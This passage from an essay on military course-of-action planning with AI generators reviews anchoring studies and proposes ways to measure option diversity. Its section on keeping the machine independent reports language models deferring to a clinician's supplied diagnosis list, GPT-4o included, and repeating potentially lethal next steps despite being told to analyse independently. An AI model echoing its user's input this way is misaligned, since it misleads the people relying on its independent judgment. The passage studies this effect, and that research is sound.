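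Late access had one advantage over no access. In the 30-minute version, the two groups made about the same number of arguments, but the late-access group's were less one-sided. Eight people who had argued only against the offer added about two arguments in its favour after consulting the chatbot. Staffs that show a finished draft to a critic hope for a similar effect.

Whether planners are short of time depends on how long they would need without a limit. Pilot participants with no time limit took about 20 minutes, so the 10-minute version gave people about half the time they would naturally use, and the 30-minute version about one and a half times as much. The brigade in the river-crossing example has 96 minutes to draft. If its planners would need three hours unaided, they resemble the 10-minute group, and starting with the generator could be the better choice. An experienced staff that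 could draft in an hour is more like the 30-minute group.

The participants, though, were members of the public working alone, who only had to accept or reject someone else's offer and faced no penalty for a wrong decision. Planners who begin alone can draw on doctrine and training, which should help them, but their habits may also lead them all to the same course of action.

### Diagnosis, where the order made little difference

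In *Who Goes First?* (2022), by Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 19 veterinary radiologists examined 40 X-rays of dogs and marked which of 33 possible findings were present in each. Eleven saw an AI's marks along with the X-ray. The other eight recorded provisional answers before seeing the AI's marks and could then revise them.

Radiologists' final answers agreed with the AI's 91 percent of the time when the AI came first and 89 percent when it came second. But most findings were absent from most X-rays. The AI marked only 11 percent of findings as present, so a radiologist who marked nothing would have agreed with it 89 percent of the time. The findings the AI did mark are therefore a more useful comparison. Radiologists marked 71 percent of these when the AI came first and 65 percent when it came second. For findings that needed urgent care, the figures were 67 and 65 percent.

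Accuracy was also nearly the same, at 91 and 90 percent, since radiologists who saw the AI's marks first followed them more often both when they were right and when they were wrong. Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image. But the radiologists who answered first changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers after seeing the AI's marks, although the marks conflicted with well over a thousand of them.

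This finding should worry anyone who wants planners to propose options first. If a staff treats the machine's options the way these radiologists treated the AI's marks, it will glance at them and keep its own plan. The study was small, but it is a better guide to how an experienced staff would behave than the online experiments are, because its participants were experts doing something close to their daily work. However, the radiologists worked alone, and no senior colleague had already announced a diagnosis.

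Radiologists who saw the AI first also agreed more with each other. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, they scored 0.55, compared with 0.49 for the others. Closer agreement might be welcome in a hospital but not on a military staff that wants different options from its planners.

Later trials used language models. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) randomly assigned clinicians to see an AI's opinion either before or after forming their own. In both orders, the AI then wrote a synthesis of where the two agreed and disagreed. The trial had 70 clinicians, and a published summary reports accuracies of 85 percent with the AI first, 82 percent with the AI second and 75 percent with conventional resources.

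Seeing the AI's answer first therefore did no visible harm and may have helped, though the three-point difference between the two orders could easily be chance in a trial of this size. The synthesis may have protected the clinicians who saw the AI's answer first by showing them disagreements they would otherwise have overlooked. A military staff could ask for a similar synthesis with little extra work.

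According to *AI Consilium* (2026), clinicians working with the AI did not clearly beat the AI working alone. When an AI is that good, people who agree with it sooner will usually score better, but this depends on the AI. *AI Consilium* also cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which deliberately biased AI recommendations lowered clinicians' accuracy, and visual explanations of the AI's reasoning didn't fully prevent this.

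The diagnostic studies are hard to apply to a staff mainly because a patient's case normally has a right answer, while a mission can have several workable courses of action and the commander wants to see more than one. As with the DASH scores, accuracy alone wouldn't show whether the range of options had narrowed.

### Keeping the machine independent

Planners who draft first usually want the generator's options to be independent of theirs, but typing their own plan into the prompt can undermine that. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) gave language models 61 published hospital cases, first without any clinician input and then with an expert clinician's list of diagnoses and next steps. They still instructed the models to do their own analysis.

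The model's diagnoses shared at least three items with the clinician's in 66 percent of runs without the list and 94 percent with it. When the researchers repeated the test with GPT-4o on material from the trial by Everett and colleagues, the share rose from 8 to 79 percent.

Some of this agreement was useful, because the expert's list contained the correct diagnosis. When the researchers used lists that left it out, the models became about 5 percentage points less likely on average to include the correct diagnosis. GPT-4o, the model in the War College game, became 30 points less likely, while one version of Gemini 3 Pro didn't get worse. GPT-4o also repeated 78 percent of the bad next steps that expert raters thought could kill the patient, compared with 26 percent for GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting.

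These were simulated conversations about medical cases, so the percentages would probably differ for courses of action, but the mechanism doesn't seem specific to medicine. If a staff mentions that it plans to cross in the north when it asks for alternatives, it may get three options that cross in the north and take them as confirmation. The staff can avoid this by leaving its plan out of the prompt.

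A critic is harder to protect because it has to read the plan. When Lopez and colleagues told three models that the clinician was uncertain, all three recovered accuracy. A staff could describe its plan to the critic as a doubtful first draft, even if the planners are confident in it.

### Writing separately, with no machine involved

Since the 1950s, psychologists have tested whether people produce more ideas together or apart. In the usual experiment, some groups discuss a problem while the members of other groups write down ideas separately. The researchers then combine each group's separate lists and remove duplicates. Most of these experiments have found that people writing separately produce more ideas in total than the same number of people talking together.

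One reason is that only one person can talk at a time, so the others forget ideas or decide not to mention them while they wait. Some also keep quiet for fear of looking foolish. Hearing others' ideas can also narrow people's thinking. Qin and colleagues cite an experiment by Kohn and Smith in which people who saw others' ideas while brainstorming came up with less varied ideas.

In the parallel order of the river-crossing example, five planners draft for 66 minutes while two run the generator. Talking around one map for that whole time would give each of the five about 13 minutes to speak. Sketching alone for the first 10 minutes would give the staff 50 person-minutes of drafting and leave 56 minutes for discussion.

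The finding also exposes a weakness in the parallel order, which separates the planners from the generator but not from each other. If the operations officer slaps the map in the first minute, as in Pitts's story, the five planners may produce only that officer's idea, and the staff will be comparing one person's work with the machine's. Most of these experiments used people of equal standing, so rank probably makes separate writing more valuable in a staff than it was in the laboratory.

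Other features of staff work count against having officers write separately. A list of ideas can be long without being any good, and the experiments mostly used simple questions that anyone could answer. In a course of action, artillery, engineers and supply must fit together, and no single officer may know enough to arrange this. Separate writing therefore suits a first sketch better than a complete course of action. It also works in a staff where the machine proposes first, although everyone will already have seen the same proposals.

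### Counting schemes of manoeuvre

An experiment with planners would need to measure how their options changed. Counting distinct schemes of manoeuvre is more useful than counting options, because staffs often have orders to produce three. The scheme of manoeuvre is the part of a course of action that describes how the units will move and fight to reach the objective. Another useful measure is how much each option differs from the machine's proposals.

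In the invented example below, a generator has proposed a frontal attack across a river at the northern site, and two staffs each write three options after seeing it. The last column counts how many of the four features differ from the generator's option. An envelopment is an attack around the enemy's flank.

| Option | Crossing | Attack | Leading unit | Start | Differences from machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
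| Machine | North | Frontal | Armour | Dawn | |
| Staff A, first | North | Frontal | Infantry | Dawn | 1 |
| Staff A, second | South | Envelopment | Armour | Night | 3 |
| Staff A, third | By helicopter | Envelopment | Infantry | Night | 4 |
| Staff B, first | North | Frontal | Armour | Night | 1 |
| Staff B, second | North | Frontal | Infantry | Dawn | 1 |
| Staff B, third | North | Frontal | Infantry | Night | 2 |

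Both staffs have three options. If options with the same crossing and type of attack count as one scheme, staff A has three schemes and staff B has one, which is the same as the machine's. On average, staff A's options differ from the machine's in 2.7 features and staff B's in 1.3.

Neither measure is enough alone. A third staff might dislike the machine's plan and write three versions of a southern envelopment, one led by armour at dawn, one by armour at night and one by infantry at night. These differ from the machine's option by two, three and four features, an average of 3.0. That is higher than staff A's average, but the commander would again have only one scheme to consider.

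An option can differ from the machine's and still be useless, as staff A's third option would be if the brigade had no helicopters. Judges should therefore first drop the options that fail the Army's screening criteria, then score the rest without knowing what each staff saw. Software that compares wording, like the kind Qin and colleagues used, would be risky because it would rate two orders that differ only in the words "northern" and "southern" as almost identical, although they describe different plans.

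The experiment would also need staffs that never see the machine's option, because officers who have learned the same doctrine may prefer the northern site anyway. If staffs without the generator also average 1.3 differences from its option, staff B's score is not evidence of anchoring.

Staff B's three variants could also have come directly from a generator. *IDEAFix* (2026) found that language models repeatedly produce familiar kinds of solution, and that prompts designed to prevent this help only partly. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests this happens because a model writes each word based on the text so far, so its first idea can influence the later ones. Asking explicitly for different ideas may help. Researchers should therefore record how many schemes the generator offered, because planners who saw only one had fewer ideas to work with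 than planners who saw three.

Plans can also become more alike across staffs even when each staff's own options are varied. *FocusGen* cites a study by Doshi and Hauser in which access to a language model improved individuals' creative work but made different people's ideas more alike. Ten brigades could each submit the same three distinct schemes, and an enemy who had fought two of those brigades would have a good idea of what a third might do.

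Recruiting enough staffs is probably the biggest practical difficulty. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect as large as the one in Qin's study (0.75 standard deviations), researchers would need about 28 staffs in each order. At seven planners per staff, that is nearly 400 officers. Testing officers individually would take fewer than 60 people, but it would leave out rank and discussion, which account for much of the difference between a staff and the people in these experiments.

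The smaller version of this test has a precedent. *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning* (Layton, Smith and McCoy, 1994) addresses the concern that planning software could fail in situations its designers hadn't anticipated. It reports identical experiments with 30 pilots and later 27 airline dispatchers, run partly to find out when computer-generated flight plans improved or worsened people's planning. A flight plan is much simpler than a brigade's river crossing, but an officer could sketch a crossing in about the same way, and staff colleges have enough officers to run the test.
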